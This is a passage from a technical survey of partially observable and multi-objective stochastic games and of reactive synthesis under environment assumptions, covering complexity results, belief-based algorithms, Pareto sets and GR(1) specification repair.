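$$K'=\text{Post}_a(K)\cap\gamma(o),$$

where $\text{Post}_a(K)$ contains every state that can follow a state in $K$ after move $a$, and $\gamma(o)$ contains every state that looks like $o$.

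For example, suppose a visitor walks along a corridor with five cells and can move at most one cell at a time. The robot has just seen the visitor in cell 3, and from now on its sensor covers only cells 1 and 2. After one move the visitor could be in cell 2, 3 or 4. If the sensor detects nobody, the belief is {3, 4}. After another move without a detection, it is {3, 4, 5}.

The agent always knows its own belief, so we can build a new game whose vertices are beliefs and in which nothing is hidden. If the original game has no random moves and the agent wants to be certain of reaching a visible goal, a solution of the new game also solves the original. But the new game can be much larger, because each belief is a non-empty set of states, and $n$ states have $2^n-1$ such sets. One visitor in a corridor with 20 cells gives about a million possible beliefs. Two visitors have 400 joint positions,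 and so about $10^{120}$ possible beliefs.

An algorithm doesn't always have to list every belief. If the agent can win from some belief, it can also win from any subset of it, because it can ignore the extra knowledge. Chatterjee, Doyen, Henzinger and Raskin therefore store only the largest winning beliefs and compute directly with those. This can save a lot of computation, but the algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case.

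### How hard the yes-or-no questions are

Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, showed that deciding who wins such games, when they involve no chance, is complete for doubly exponential time as a function of the memory needed to write down one position. Since $s$ bits can describe $2^s$ positions, the time is only singly exponential in the size of a graph that lists every position. Chatterjee and colleagues restate the result for such graphs. Deciding whether an agent that sees only part of the state has a strategy that always reaches the goal is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the agent sees the whole state, the same question takes polynomial time.

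When the game includes chance, we can ask whether the agent can reach the goal against every environment with probability 1, or at least with positive probability. Suppose the agent may randomise and remembers its own moves, and the environment sees everything. Deciding whether the agent can reach the goal with probability 1 is then EXPTIME-complete, and the agent can base its strategy on its belief. Deciding whether it can do so with positive probability takes only polynomial time, because the agent can choose every move at random, so an algorithm only has to check whether the environment can avoid the goal with certainty.

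Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, let both players be partly blind. They prove that exactly one of the following holds:

- The agent has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1.
- The environment has a strategy that always prevents this.
- Each player has a strategy that wins with positive probability whatever the other does.

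Deciding whether the agent can win with positive probability takes exponential time, and deciding whether it can win with probability 1 takes doubly exponential time. The second problem is harder because the environment has to consider what the agent might believe, and each belief is a set of states the game could be in. Five states have 32 subsets, and there are more than four billion possible collections of those subsets.

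A guarantee of winning with positive probability can be very weak. In the hill game, where the agent runs home past an environment with one snowball, the agent can get home with probability 0.999999. The environment still wins with positive probability if it secretly tosses a coin at the start. On heads, it never throws. On tails, it throws with probability 1/2 in each round. An agent that never runs is stuck forever if the coin came up heads, and an agent that might run in some round might be hit if it came up tails. The environment needs only one bit of memory to store the result of the toss, but the agent must not be able to read it.

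The threshold question is undecidable even with one player. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the agent can reach the goal with probability at least 1/2, which Chatterjee and Doyen note follows from a result Paz published in 1971. It is also undecidable in general whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. Some special classes are easier. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies models in which the agent learns the exact state from time to time. In these models, an agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 can also attain it, and deciding whether it can is EXPTIME-complete.

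### When a belief is not enough

Many controllers have no source of randomness, and most others use a pseudo-random generator. Chatterjee and Doyen treat such generators as deterministic because an all-powerful adversary could predict them. In the trolley game, such an adversary would reduce the robot's guarantee from 1/2 to 0.

A deterministic agent may have to remember more than its belief. In a game similar to one of Chatterjee and Doyen's examples, the environment permanently locks one of two doors. The other door sticks, and each push opens it with probability 1/2. The robot cannot tell a locked door from a stuck one, so after any number of failed pushes its belief still contains both possibilities. If its move depends only on its belief, it pushes the same door forever, and the environment can lock that door at the start. Pushing the doors alternately succeeds with probability 1.

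Chatterjee and Doyen solve the problem by adding to the belief a list of obligations, the possible states in which the agent still has to give itself some chance of reaching the goal. At first the list contains both "left locked" and "right locked". Pushing the left door removes "right locked", which leaves only "left locked", so the robot pushes the right door next. When the list is empty, the agent refills it with every state in the belief. An agent that keeps emptying the list reaches the goal with probability 1.

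Each state is outside the belief, in the belief only, or in both the belief and the list, so there are at most $3^n$ combinations. Exponential memory is therefore enough, and some games require it. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete.

If the agent sees the whole state and the environment sees only part of it, an agent that can randomise needs no memory. A deterministic agent may need an enormous amount, because it has to find a substitute for random choice. It can use past chance events that the environment did not see. For example, if one of these events moved the token left or right, the agent can play one move after left and another after right, which looks random to the environment.

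But the agent loses some of its secret histories with each use. Any move the environment makes may defeat half of the histories that it cannot tell apart, so getting through $k$ such steps takes $2^k$ histories. Chatterjee and Doyen build a game with several stores of secret histories, where every addition to one store halves the stores filled earlier. To get $k$ histories in one store, the agent must first collect $k2^k$ in the store before it. Starting from 1, the required amounts are 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. The memory needed is non-elementary, meaning it outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

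The table summarises the results for reaching a goal. "Randomised" means that the agent sees which moves its random choices produced.

| Who is partly blind | Agent's strategy | Positive probability | Probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Randomised | P-complete, no memory | EXPTIME-complete, exponential memory |
| Agent | Deterministic | EXPTIME-complete, exponential memory | EXPTIME-complete, exponential memory |
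| Environment | Randomised | no memory | no memory |
| Environment | Deterministic | non-elementary memory | non-elementary memory |
| Both | Randomised | EXPTIME-complete, no memory | 2EXPTIME-complete, exponential memory |
| Both | Deterministic | finite but at least non-elementary memory | finite but at least non-elementary memory |

(P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and 2EXPTIME is the class for doubly exponential time.)

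Chatterjee and Doyen showed that beliefs are not always enough when the agent cannot see which moves its random choices produced, contrary to a 2009 claim by Gripon and Serre. In that case, winning with probability 1 is as hard as it is for a deterministic agent, and if both players see only part of the state, the memory needed can be non-elementary.

### Assuming that the environment sees everything

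Nobody can be sure what an attacker knows. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give the example of someone defending a computer network against an intruder who may have inside information. They recommend assuming that the intruder knows everything. A partly blind environment can choose only from a set $T_{\text{blind}}$ of strategies, which is part of the set $T$ available to an environment that sees everything. For every agent strategy $\sigma$, therefore,

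$$\inf_{\tau\in T}P(\sigma,\tau)\le\inf_{\tau\in T_{\text{blind}}}P(\sigma,\tau).$$

Any guarantee the agent has against a fully informed environment also holds against a less informed one. Analyzing the game as if the agent saw the full state, while the environment still sees only part of it, gives an upper limit on the probability the real agent can guarantee. If that limit is below the promised probability, no strategy lets the real agent guarantee what was promised.

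"Everything" includes the state and all past moves but not the agent's next random choice.

Assuming a fully informed environment can be very pessimistic. Suppose a robot hides behind one of ten exits, and the environment then blocks one exit. If the environment can see the robot, it always blocks that exit, so the guaranteed probability of escape is 0. If it can't, a robot that picks its exit at random escapes with probability 0.9. Bluffing and hiding don't work against a fully informed environment, so a strategy computed against one may neglect both.

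Assuming that the environment sees everything also makes the game much easier to solve. If both players see only part of the state, the agent may need to consider what the environment believes, what it believes about the agent's beliefs, and so on without end. Horák and colleagues call this the problem of nested beliefs. An environment that sees everything can work out exactly what the agent believes, and the agent knows that the environment knows the true state, so neither has to guess what the other believes.

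### Bounds for games with a partly blind agent

Discounting later rewards makes it possible to approximate the game's value, even though exact threshold questions can remain undecidable. With a discount factor of 0.95, all rewards after the hundredth move together contribute less than 0.6 per cent of the maximum possible total. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave the first general algorithm with a guaranteed error bound for games in which the agent sees only part of the state and its opponent sees all of it.

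A belief is now a list of probabilities, one for each state. Suppose the trolley is in the left corridor with a known probability $b$. Going left succeeds with probability $1-b$ and going right with probability $b$, so the robot's best chance of success is $\max(b,1-b)$. Any fixed strategy's result is linear in the belief, and the value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. This remains true with an active environment, because the environment knows the true state and can choose its best response for each state separately.

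Heuristic search value iteration uses this shape to keep a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief. The lower bound is the maximum of the linear functions found so far. It starts at the value of playing at random, which is 1/2 in the trolley game. The upper bound starts at the value of the game in which the agent sees everything, which is 1. One update at $b=0.9$ finds the strategy of going right and brings both bounds there to 0.9. Since the value is convex, the straight line between two known upper bounds is also an upper bound, so the update also lowers the upper bound at other beliefs. At $b=0.45$ it falls to 0.95, although the true value is 0.55.

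In a longer game, the next belief depends on how the environment plays. If it chooses move $a'$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a'\mid s)$, and the agent makes move $a$ and observes $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s')=\frac{1}{\Pr(o\mid a,\pi)}\sum_{s,a'}b(s)\,\pi(a'\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a,a'),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of observing $o$ and moving to $s'$. The agent doesn't know $\pi$, so the algorithm solves a game of one move at each belief it visits, using linear programming and the current bounds for what follows. It then goes on to the next belief whose gap between the bounds contributes most to the gap at the start. On the way back it updates the bounds at all the beliefs it visited, and it repeats this until the gap at the start is small enough. The agent's guarantee doesn't depend on the environment actually playing $\pi$, because the lower bound comes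 from the worst-case results of strategies the agent can play.

Horák and colleagues tested the method on security games with rewards scaled to a range of 100. They aimed for a gap of at most 1 and allowed ten hours on one processor core.

| Game | States | Transitions | Time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pursuers, 3×3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 4.5 seconds | at most 1 |
| Two pursuers, 3×8 grid | 3,171 | 92,531 | 10 hours | 1.245 |
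| Intruder, one defender in each of two zones | 964 | 9,633 | 640 seconds | at most 1 |
| Intruder, an extra defender in the first zone | 4,656 | 121,239 | 560 seconds | at most 1 |

The game with the extra defender has almost five times as many states but takes slightly less time to solve, because a single defender in the first zone has a harder coordination problem. The 2017 implementation needed 27 minutes for the larger game. In the hardest patrolling games, where a guard must reach an attacked target within four steps, 70 per cent of runs reached the desired precision. The others still had an average gap of 3.77 after ten hours. By comparison, bounded value iteration solved a fully observed robot model with 480,464 states in a second.

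A small gap here applies to the discounted reward, not the probability of eventual success. With a discount factor of 0.95, catching the intruder after 20 moves earns only 36 points out of 100. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes the discount and penalises the agent for every move until it reaches the goal. Its algorithm solves versions of the game with a limited number of moves. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) handles larger games by summarising beliefs, but Horák and colleagues say this gives up the theoretical guarantees.

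Observations can also come from a neural network, a case that *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) studies. (Training an agent to play a game with hidden information is a different approach, and it leaves the problem of testing the result.)

Horák and Bosanský's *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* covers games where both players see only part of the state. It avoids nested beliefs by requiring all observations to be public, so that each player can reconstruct what the other believes. Its algorithm handles games with hundreds of states. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) removes the requirement of public observations for games of limited length, with a solver that provably comes within any chosen error of the optimum in finite time. *ε-Optimally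 Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) and *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) continue this work. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) applies a form of policy iteration, also called strategy improvement, to zero-sum games with partial observation.

The same games can describe an agent that has several candidate models of its environment and doesn't know which is correct. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) treats the choice of model as a hidden move by a fully informed opponent, so a solver for games where the agent sees only part of the state can also find a strategy that works for every candidate.

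## Several objectives at once

A hospital robot should deliver medicine without hitting anyone or draining its battery. With a single objective, we can rank the robot's strategies by the probability of success they guarantee. With two, one strategy may guarantee delivery with probability 0.99 and safety with probability 0.95, while another guarantees 0.95 and 0.99, so neither is better overall. The environment also has an easier task, because it only has to push one of the probabilities below its required level.

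### The set of achievable guarantees

Suppose the agent has objectives $O_1,\dots,O_n$, each of which is to reach some vertices or to avoid them. A strategy $\sigma$ achieves the thresholds $(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ from vertex $v$ if

$$P_v^{\sigma,\tau}(O_i)\ge p_i\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every environment strategy } \tau.$$

This requirement is a conjunction of thresholds, meaning that all of them must hold at once. The Pareto set consists of the best achievable combinations of thresholds, in which none can be raised without lowering another. Limits on cost can be expressed in the same way by counting each unit of cost as a reward of −1. Brenguier and Forejt give the example of a heating controller that balances energy use against comfort while the environment opens and shuts the doors (*Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games*, 2016).

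Suppose the robot carries one dose for ward A and one for ward B. It can go to either ward first, but after the first delivery the environment can lock the door to the other. The robot can guarantee a delivery to either ward with probability 1 by going there first, but it cannot guarantee both, because an environment that always locks the door allows only one delivery.

Without randomness, the best guarantees are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its first ward, it guarantees (1/2, 1/2), and a biased coin gives any other pair that adds up to 1. A coin toss never improves the guarantee when there is only one goal, but here the robot needs one to achieve a nonzero guarantee for both wards.

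### When the order of commitment matters

Suppose the robot has only one dose, and a fair coin decides whether the robot or the environment picks which ward gets it. If the robot picks A with probability $x$ and the environment picks A with probability $y$, ward A gets the dose with probability $(x+y)/2$ and ward B with probability $1-(x+y)/2$.

If the robot commits first, the environment can choose $y=0$ to hurt A or $y=1$ to hurt B, so the robot can guarantee only $x/2$ for A and $(1-x)/2$ for B, for example 1/4 each when $x=1/2$. If the environment commits first, the robot can choose $x=1-y$, and each ward gets the dose with probability 1/2. So if both thresholds are 1/2, neither player has a strategy that works against every reply.

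In *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) note that determinacy can fail with only two objectives. Requiring a probability of exactly $p$ already imposes two thresholds, at least $p$ and at most $p$.

With one objective, an auditor can refute any false promise by presenting a single environment strategy. The promise of 1/2 for each ward is false, but no single environment strategy refutes it, because the robot has a reply to each one that fulfils the promise. A worst-case guarantee therefore has to assume that the agent commits to its strategy before the environment does.

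### Computing with sets instead of numbers

The value equations still work if each vertex has a set of achievable thresholds instead of a number. At an environment vertex, the agent can guarantee only what it can guarantee from every successor, so the set is the intersection of the successors' sets. At an agent vertex, the set is the union of the successors' sets and all mixtures of their elements, because the agent can randomise. At a chance vertex, it is the weighted average of the successors' sets.

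In the game with one dose, the robot's vertex has all pairs with $p_A+p_B\le1$, while the environment's vertex has only (0, 0). Averaging the two sets gives all pairs with $p_A+p_B\le1/2$, as calculated above.

Chen and colleagues apply these equations repeatedly to approximate the Pareto set in stopping games, and bound the number of rounds needed. For two objectives with rewards of at most 1, 20 vertices, fair coins and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 460 million rounds. The approximation can also become more complicated with each round. In a game given by Brenguier and Forejt, it has $n-1$ corners after $n$ rounds, although the Pareto curve it approaches has only two, at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

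An approximation cannot settle whether a target exactly on the Pareto curve is achievable. Brenguier and Forejt solve this problem for stopping games with two objectives, each an expected total reward. They prove that the curve has finitely many corners. An algorithm can therefore try one corner per vertex, then two, and so on, each time checking whether some choice of corners satisfies the equations. The search always ends, but the theorem gives no bound on how many corners it may have to try. The result also covers two discounted rewards in any stochastic game, because discounting is equivalent to stopping with some probability at each step. The proof follows the slope of the curve from vertex to vertex, and its lemmas do not extend easily to three objectives.

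Brenguier and Forejt give an exponential-time algorithm for any number of objectives in determined games, where the order of commitment doesn't matter. It computes the set achievable against each positional environment strategy and intersects these sets. In the game with one dose, which is not determined, the algorithm would wrongly return every pair in which both thresholds are at most 1/2. In a stopping game, one can detect such a mistake because the sets the algorithm returns don't satisfy the equations.

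*Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) drops the stopping condition. Its algorithm approximates the Pareto set to any precision for any number of reachability targets. Loops can again keep the upper bound too high, and the algorithm again lowers it to what the agent can get by leaving. But the worst exit now depends on the agent's priorities. If one exit guarantees (0.5, 0.9) and another (0.9, 0.5), the environment steers an agent that gives most weight to the first target to the first exit. The algorithm therefore divides the possible trade-offs into finitely many regions, so that the environment ranks its moves the same way throughout each region, and lowers the bound in each one separately.

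A user can stop this algorithm at any time and read off the remaining error, but Ashok and colleagues give no bound on how long it takes to reach a given precision. No one yet knows whether any algorithm can decide exact thresholds for all such games. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### A strategy that can never repeat itself

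Chen and colleagues also show that the agent may need infinite memory, even in a stopping game with three reachability targets. In their game, every play ends at exactly one target, and the agent must reach each target with probability at least 1/3, so it must reach each with probability exactly 1/3.

The game alternates between two kinds of round, and half of the remaining probability stops in each round. In odd rounds, the agent chooses what fraction of the stopping probability goes to target 1, and the rest is split between targets 2 and 3 in the ratio 1 to 3. In even rounds, it chooses the fraction for target 2, and targets 1 and 3 share the rest equally. After each round, the environment can end the game with a check, which gives exactly a third of the remaining probability to the target whose share the agent has just chosen. The agent passes the check only if that target already has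 a third of the probability that stopped before the check.

In the first round, the agent gives target 1 a fraction of 1/3. Target 2 then has only 1/6 of the stopped probability, so the agent has to make up for this in the second round with a fraction of 2/3. That leaves target 1 short, and so on. The required fractions are

$$\tfrac13,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac56,\ \tfrac56,\ \tfrac{11}{12},\ \tfrac{11}{12},\ \dots$$

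The fractions approach 1 without reaching it. A strategy whose choices depend on finitely many memory states, updated deterministically, can use only finitely many fractions, so the environment can defeat it with a well-timed check.

A similar construction stores a whole number $c$ as the probability $2/(3\cdot2^c)$, and the environment's checks force the agent to update it correctly. Such games can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent has a deterministic strategy that meets all its thresholds, even in stopping games with only reachability targets. The proof doesn't cover agents that randomise.

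### Requirements without numbers

The problem becomes decidable in many cases if each objective only has to hold with probability 1 or with positive probability. An agent that must give each of several events a positive probability can have one strategy for each event and pick one at random at the start. For conjunctions that also include reaching targets with probability 1, an algorithm can record which targets play has already visited. With $n$ targets, this multiplies the number of vertices by up to $2^n$, but each target is added to the record only once. The algorithm therefore only has to search fairly short paths, which it can do with polynomial memory.

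*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) classifies formulas that combine such requirements with "and" and "or". Each objective is either to reach a set of vertices or to stay inside a set.

| Formula | Determined? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only "and", or only "or" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "And" and "or", with every requirement for probability 1, or every one for positive probability | yes | PSPACE-complete |
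| "And" and "or", with both kinds of requirement, but none to stay inside a set with positive probability | no | NEXPTIME-complete |
| "And" and "or", with no restriction | no | NEXPTIME-hard, possibly undecidable |

(NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long.)

A small game shows how determinacy fails. The agent either stops at vertex *s* or passes the move to the environment, which chooses between *t* and *u*. The agent wins if play reaches *t* with probability 1, or if *s* and *u* both have positive probability. If the agent has to commit to a strategy first, it loses, because the environment can sometimes choose *u* when the agent always passes, and always choose *t* when the agent sometimes stops. If the environment has to commit first, the agent can win against either of these strategies. Several requirements of the form "if the assumption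 holds, so does the guarantee" can together produce formulas that mix probability-1 and positive-probability conditions in this way.

### A strict order of importance

A designer can avoid trade-offs by ranking the objectives. In *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023), the agent first optimises the most important objective, then picks the best strategy for the second objective among those that are optimal for the first, and so on. Under this lexicographic order, the result (0.99, 0.1) ranks above (0.98, 1).

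*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* solves these games as a sequence of games with one objective each. After each game, the algorithm deletes every move that isn't optimal for that game's objective. But this alone can give the wrong strategy. In the example game, suppose the second objective is to avoid damage, and the 1/2 gamble damages the robot whenever it fails. Add a careful gamble at *a* with the same chance of success that causes damage in only half of its failures. All three moves at *a* are optimal for the first objective, since each leads to a value of 1/2. Solving for safety next would make the robot circle between *a* and *e* forever, where it is never damaged but never succeeds.

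The algorithm therefore makes the agent continue until it has reached the main goal or lost all chance of reaching it, and counts safety only from that point. The careful gamble then scores 3/4, the other gamble 1/2 and circling 0, so the lexicographic value is (1/2, 3/4).

If play stops at every target, the algorithm solves about one ordinary game per objective, and the threshold question is in NP ∩ coNP. If it solves those games with the polynomial-time algorithm on Kalai's list of November 2026, it also runs in polynomial time on these lexicographic games. If play continues after a target, the agent has to remember which targets it has visited, which can take $2^n-1$ memory states. For example, a robot whose main task is to reach a ward may have to visit the less important pharmacy first, because a visitor could trap it in the ward. The threshold question stays in NP ∩ coNP for any fixed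 number of objectives. When the number is not fixed, the question is PSPACE-hard, and yes and no answers both have certificates of at most exponential size.

Only the first number in a lexicographic value is guaranteed against every environment. Suppose the environment can choose between a corridor where the robot delivers with probability 0.98 and is never damaged, and one where it delivers with probability 0.99 and is always damaged. The lexicographic value is (0.98, 1), because an environment whose first priority is preventing delivery chooses the first corridor. An environment whose first priority is damaging the robot chooses the second, so the probabilities the robot can guarantee are 0.98 for delivery and 0 for avoiding damage.

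A strict order can also leave almost no choice of moves for the later objectives. In one test, a robot had to rescue a person from a burning building and, as its second objective, avoid damage. The model had 400,000 states with an average of 2.52 moves each, and the first objective reduced that average to 1.01. The program took 548 seconds, compared with 435 for solving the two objectives separately. It used value iteration without an upper bound, so its values were not exact. Errors matter more here than with one objective, because even a small one can break a tie between moves and remove a move that the second objective needs.

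For endless tasks, Chatterjee and colleagues solve the lexicographic problem only in MDPs. Their algorithm takes polynomial time if each task is a Streett condition.

### What a single weighted score loses

Giving each objective a weight and maximising the total turns the problem back into a game with one number, but in the game with two doses no choice of weights singles out the even split. With unequal weights, the robot goes to the same ward first every time, and the other ward's guarantee is 0. With equal weights, every way of choosing the first ward guarantees the same total, so a solver may return any of them, not necessarily the fair coin.

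A strategy can also guarantee a high total without guaranteeing much for each objective. In the game with one dose, the probabilities for the two wards always add up to 1, so every strategy gets a perfect score under equal weights. But the separate guarantees for the two wards add up to at most 1/2, and if the robot and the environment both always choose A, ward B never gets medicine.

Weighting the objectives works when the agent needs to meet only one of several thresholds on expected total rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that the agent can do this exactly when, for some choice of weights, it can guarantee an expected weighted sum of rewards at least as large as the weighted sum of the thresholds. A positional strategy is then enough. Deciding whether the agent can do this is still NP-complete, because it requires finding suitable weights.

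A very large weight on the first objective can imitate lexicographic order when play stops at every target. In a game with $r$ fair coins, different probabilities differ by at least $1/16^r$, so any weight above $16^r$ is enough. With 20 coins, $16^r$ is about $10^{24}$, and at that weight ordinary computer arithmetic would lose the second objective in rounding.

The alternative is to compute the Pareto set first and let the designer choose a point on it. *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2013) does this for a self-driving car in a city, modelled as a stopping game. It builds the car's strategy from the Pareto sets and keeps the strategy compact by randomising its memory updates. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives* (Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) uses approximate Pareto sets to find strategies that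 keep several long-run averages above their thresholds with probability 1.

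## Assumptions about the environment in reactive synthesis

Every game so far started from a graph, whereas reactive synthesis starts from a written requirement. A program either builds a controller that meets the requirement for every possible sequence of inputs or shows that no such controller exists. Many sensible requirements are impossible to meet because an unrestricted environment can block almost any task. Designers therefore add assumptions about the environment, and the controller is guaranteed to meet the requirement only where those assumptions are true.

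### From a formula to a game

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for digital circuits in 1957. In each of infinitely many steps, the environment sets some input signals and the controller sets some output signals. Designers usually write the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "always", F "eventually" and X "in the next step". For example, G(request → F grant) requires a grant to eventually follow every request.

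A requirement is realisable if a single controller satisfies it for every input sequence; one satisfying run is not enough. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, gives the example of a system that must issue a grant exactly when a request is about to arrive, which would require knowing future inputs.

The standard algorithm turns the formula into a game in three stages:

1. It translates the formula into an automaton that reads an infinite run and accepts it if marked states keep recurring. This automaton may guess what happens later in the run.
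2. A controller cannot guess later inputs, so the algorithm converts the automaton into a deterministic one with a priority on each state.
3. It splits each state so that the controller picks the outputs and the environment picks the inputs. The result is a parity game without chance, which the controller wins if the lowest recurring priority is even.

The first two stages can each cause exponential growth. Ignoring constants, a formula with ten operators can lead to an automaton with 1,024 states, and then to a game with $2^{1024}$ states, a 309-digit number. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in running time in the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would not change this, because the game can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

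### An arbiter that the environment can block

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a simplified version of a hardware specification that they had found hard to analyse. An arbiter reads the signals "request" and "cancel" and controls the signal "grant". It has two rules:

- After every request, there must be a grant in some later step: G(request → X F grant).
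- After a cancellation or a grant, there must be no grant in the next step: G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant).

No controller can obey both rules, because the environment can send a request and a cancellation in every step. The second rule then forbids every grant after the first step, so all the requests go unanswered.

A parity game without chance always has a winner, and the winner has a positional strategy. So whenever no controller exists, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, that a finite-state machine can carry out. The counterstrategy proves that the requirement is impossible to meet. It also helps explain why, because the designer can play the controller's part, try any outputs, and see how the counterstrategy defeats them. For the arbiter, the counterstrategy needs only one state, because it requests and cancels at every step.

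### Which assumption to add

Several assumptions might rescue the arbiter:

| Assumption | Does a controller exist? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The environment never cancels: G ¬cancel | yes | The controller can ignore the cancel signal |
| Steps without a cancellation keep recurring: GF ¬cancel | yes | Restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| A step without a cancellation comes at or after each request: G(request → F ¬cancel) | no | |
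| A step without a cancellation comes after each request: G(request → X F ¬cancel) | yes | Restricts the environment even after the arbiter has answered |

The third assumption fails because the environment can still leave a request ungranted forever. Suppose the environment sends a request without a cancellation. If the arbiter grants it in the next step, the environment sends another request in that same step, also without a cancellation, and then cancels forever. The first grant rules out a grant in the following step, and the cancellations rule out all later ones. If the arbiter waits instead, the environment starts cancelling at once. Under the second or fourth assumption, the arbiter can issue a grant whenever the previous step contained neither a grant nor a cancellation.

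A single weakest assumption may not exist. Suppose an output must either stay on until signal A arrives or stay off until signal B arrives. Assuming that A eventually arrives is enough, and so is assuming that B does. But assuming only that at least one of them arrives is not enough, because the controller must choose between on and off in the first step without knowing which signal will arrive.

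Chatterjee and colleagues compute assumptions in two steps. First, they find all positions from which the two players could still meet the requirement by cooperating, and forbid the environment's moves out of this set. This step takes polynomial time in the size of the game. It forbids nothing in the arbiter's game, because the players could still meet the requirement by cooperating after any single cancellation.

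The second step adds fairness. If play visits an environment vertex infinitely often, the environment must take each of its "fair" moves there infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so the algorithm starts by making every move fair and then removes moves from the set one at a time, as long as the controller can still win.

To test a set of fair moves, the algorithm adds a lottery at each vertex that has any. The lottery either picks one of the fair moves or lets the environment choose among the other moves. If play visits the vertex infinitely often, the lottery picks every fair move there infinitely often with probability 1. The controller can beat every fair environment exactly when it can win this stochastic parity game with probability 1, and the exact probabilities in the lottery don't affect the result.

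In the example game, assuming that the move from *e* to the 3/4 gamble is fair raises the value at *a* to 3/4, as a lottery at *e* did, but does not require specifying a probability. The environment may still send play back a million times before making that move.

Computed assumptions can be hard to read, which is a problem because a person has to judge whether they are true of the real environment. Chatterjee and colleagues could not express the assumption for the arbiter in LTL and had to draw it as an automaton.

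*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) instead looks for simple formulas that hold in every run of a counterstrategy and uses their negations as candidate assumptions. For the arbiter, one such formula is "the environment always cancels", and its negation requires at least one step without a cancellation. This assumption is too weak, because the environment can satisfy it before sending its first request. In the new counterstrategy, the environment eventually cancels forever, and ruling that out gives the second assumption in the table.

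*Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) explains that the search branches because each counterstrategy can suggest several candidate assumptions. The 2013 method searches only to a fixed depth, so it may miss a solution. If it finds one, a controller exists under the new assumption, but the assumption may still be false.

### A fragment with a polynomial game

Many specifications fit a restricted form called generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

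$$(\mathsf{GF}\,a_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,a_m)\rightarrow(\mathsf{GF}\,g_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,g_n).$$

If every assumption $a_i$ holds infinitely often, every guarantee $g_j$ must too. Rules about single steps, such as the arbiter's second rule, restrict the moves in the game. The arbiter's first rule becomes "infinitely often, no request is waiting", and one extra bit records whether one is.

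*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) solves these games in $O(mnN^2)$ symbolic steps, where $N$ is the number of states. One symbolic step computes all the states from which a player can force play into a given set. The designer supplies the requirements as deterministic automata, which avoids both exponential translations, but $N$ can still grow exponentially with the number of signals.

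The method handled an arbiter for a widely used on-chip bus, while earlier work had managed only toy examples. According to *Spectra* (2019), GR(1) covers most of the well-known patterns that designers write in LTL. It cannot express some LTL requirements, such as Streett conditions.

The algorithm finds the largest set of states from which the controller can pursue every guarantee in turn. At each step, the controller must be able to do one of the following:

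- satisfy the current guarantee and stay in the set;
- move closer to satisfying it;
- keep play among states where some assumption $a_i$ is false.

If play stays among those last states forever, the assumption fails and the formula is true, whatever happens to the guarantees.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A controller can sometimes satisfy a specification by making one of its assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes an environment that must send infinitely many requests but may not repeat a request before it gets a grant. If the controller never issues a grant, the environment must either repeat a request too early or stop after the first one. Either way it violates an assumption, so the useless controller counts as correct.

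GR(1) tools often use a stricter reading, under which the controller must obey its step-by-step rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own. This rules out the useless controller if each grant is due in the next step, but not if grants are only due "eventually", because then the controller never breaks its rule at any particular step.

Synthesis tools do produce controllers that meet their specification by preventing the environment from satisfying its assumptions. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) consider a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells. The robot must keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. Both could do so by taking turns crossing the middle, but the tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot moves to one of the obstacle's corners and stays there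 forever.

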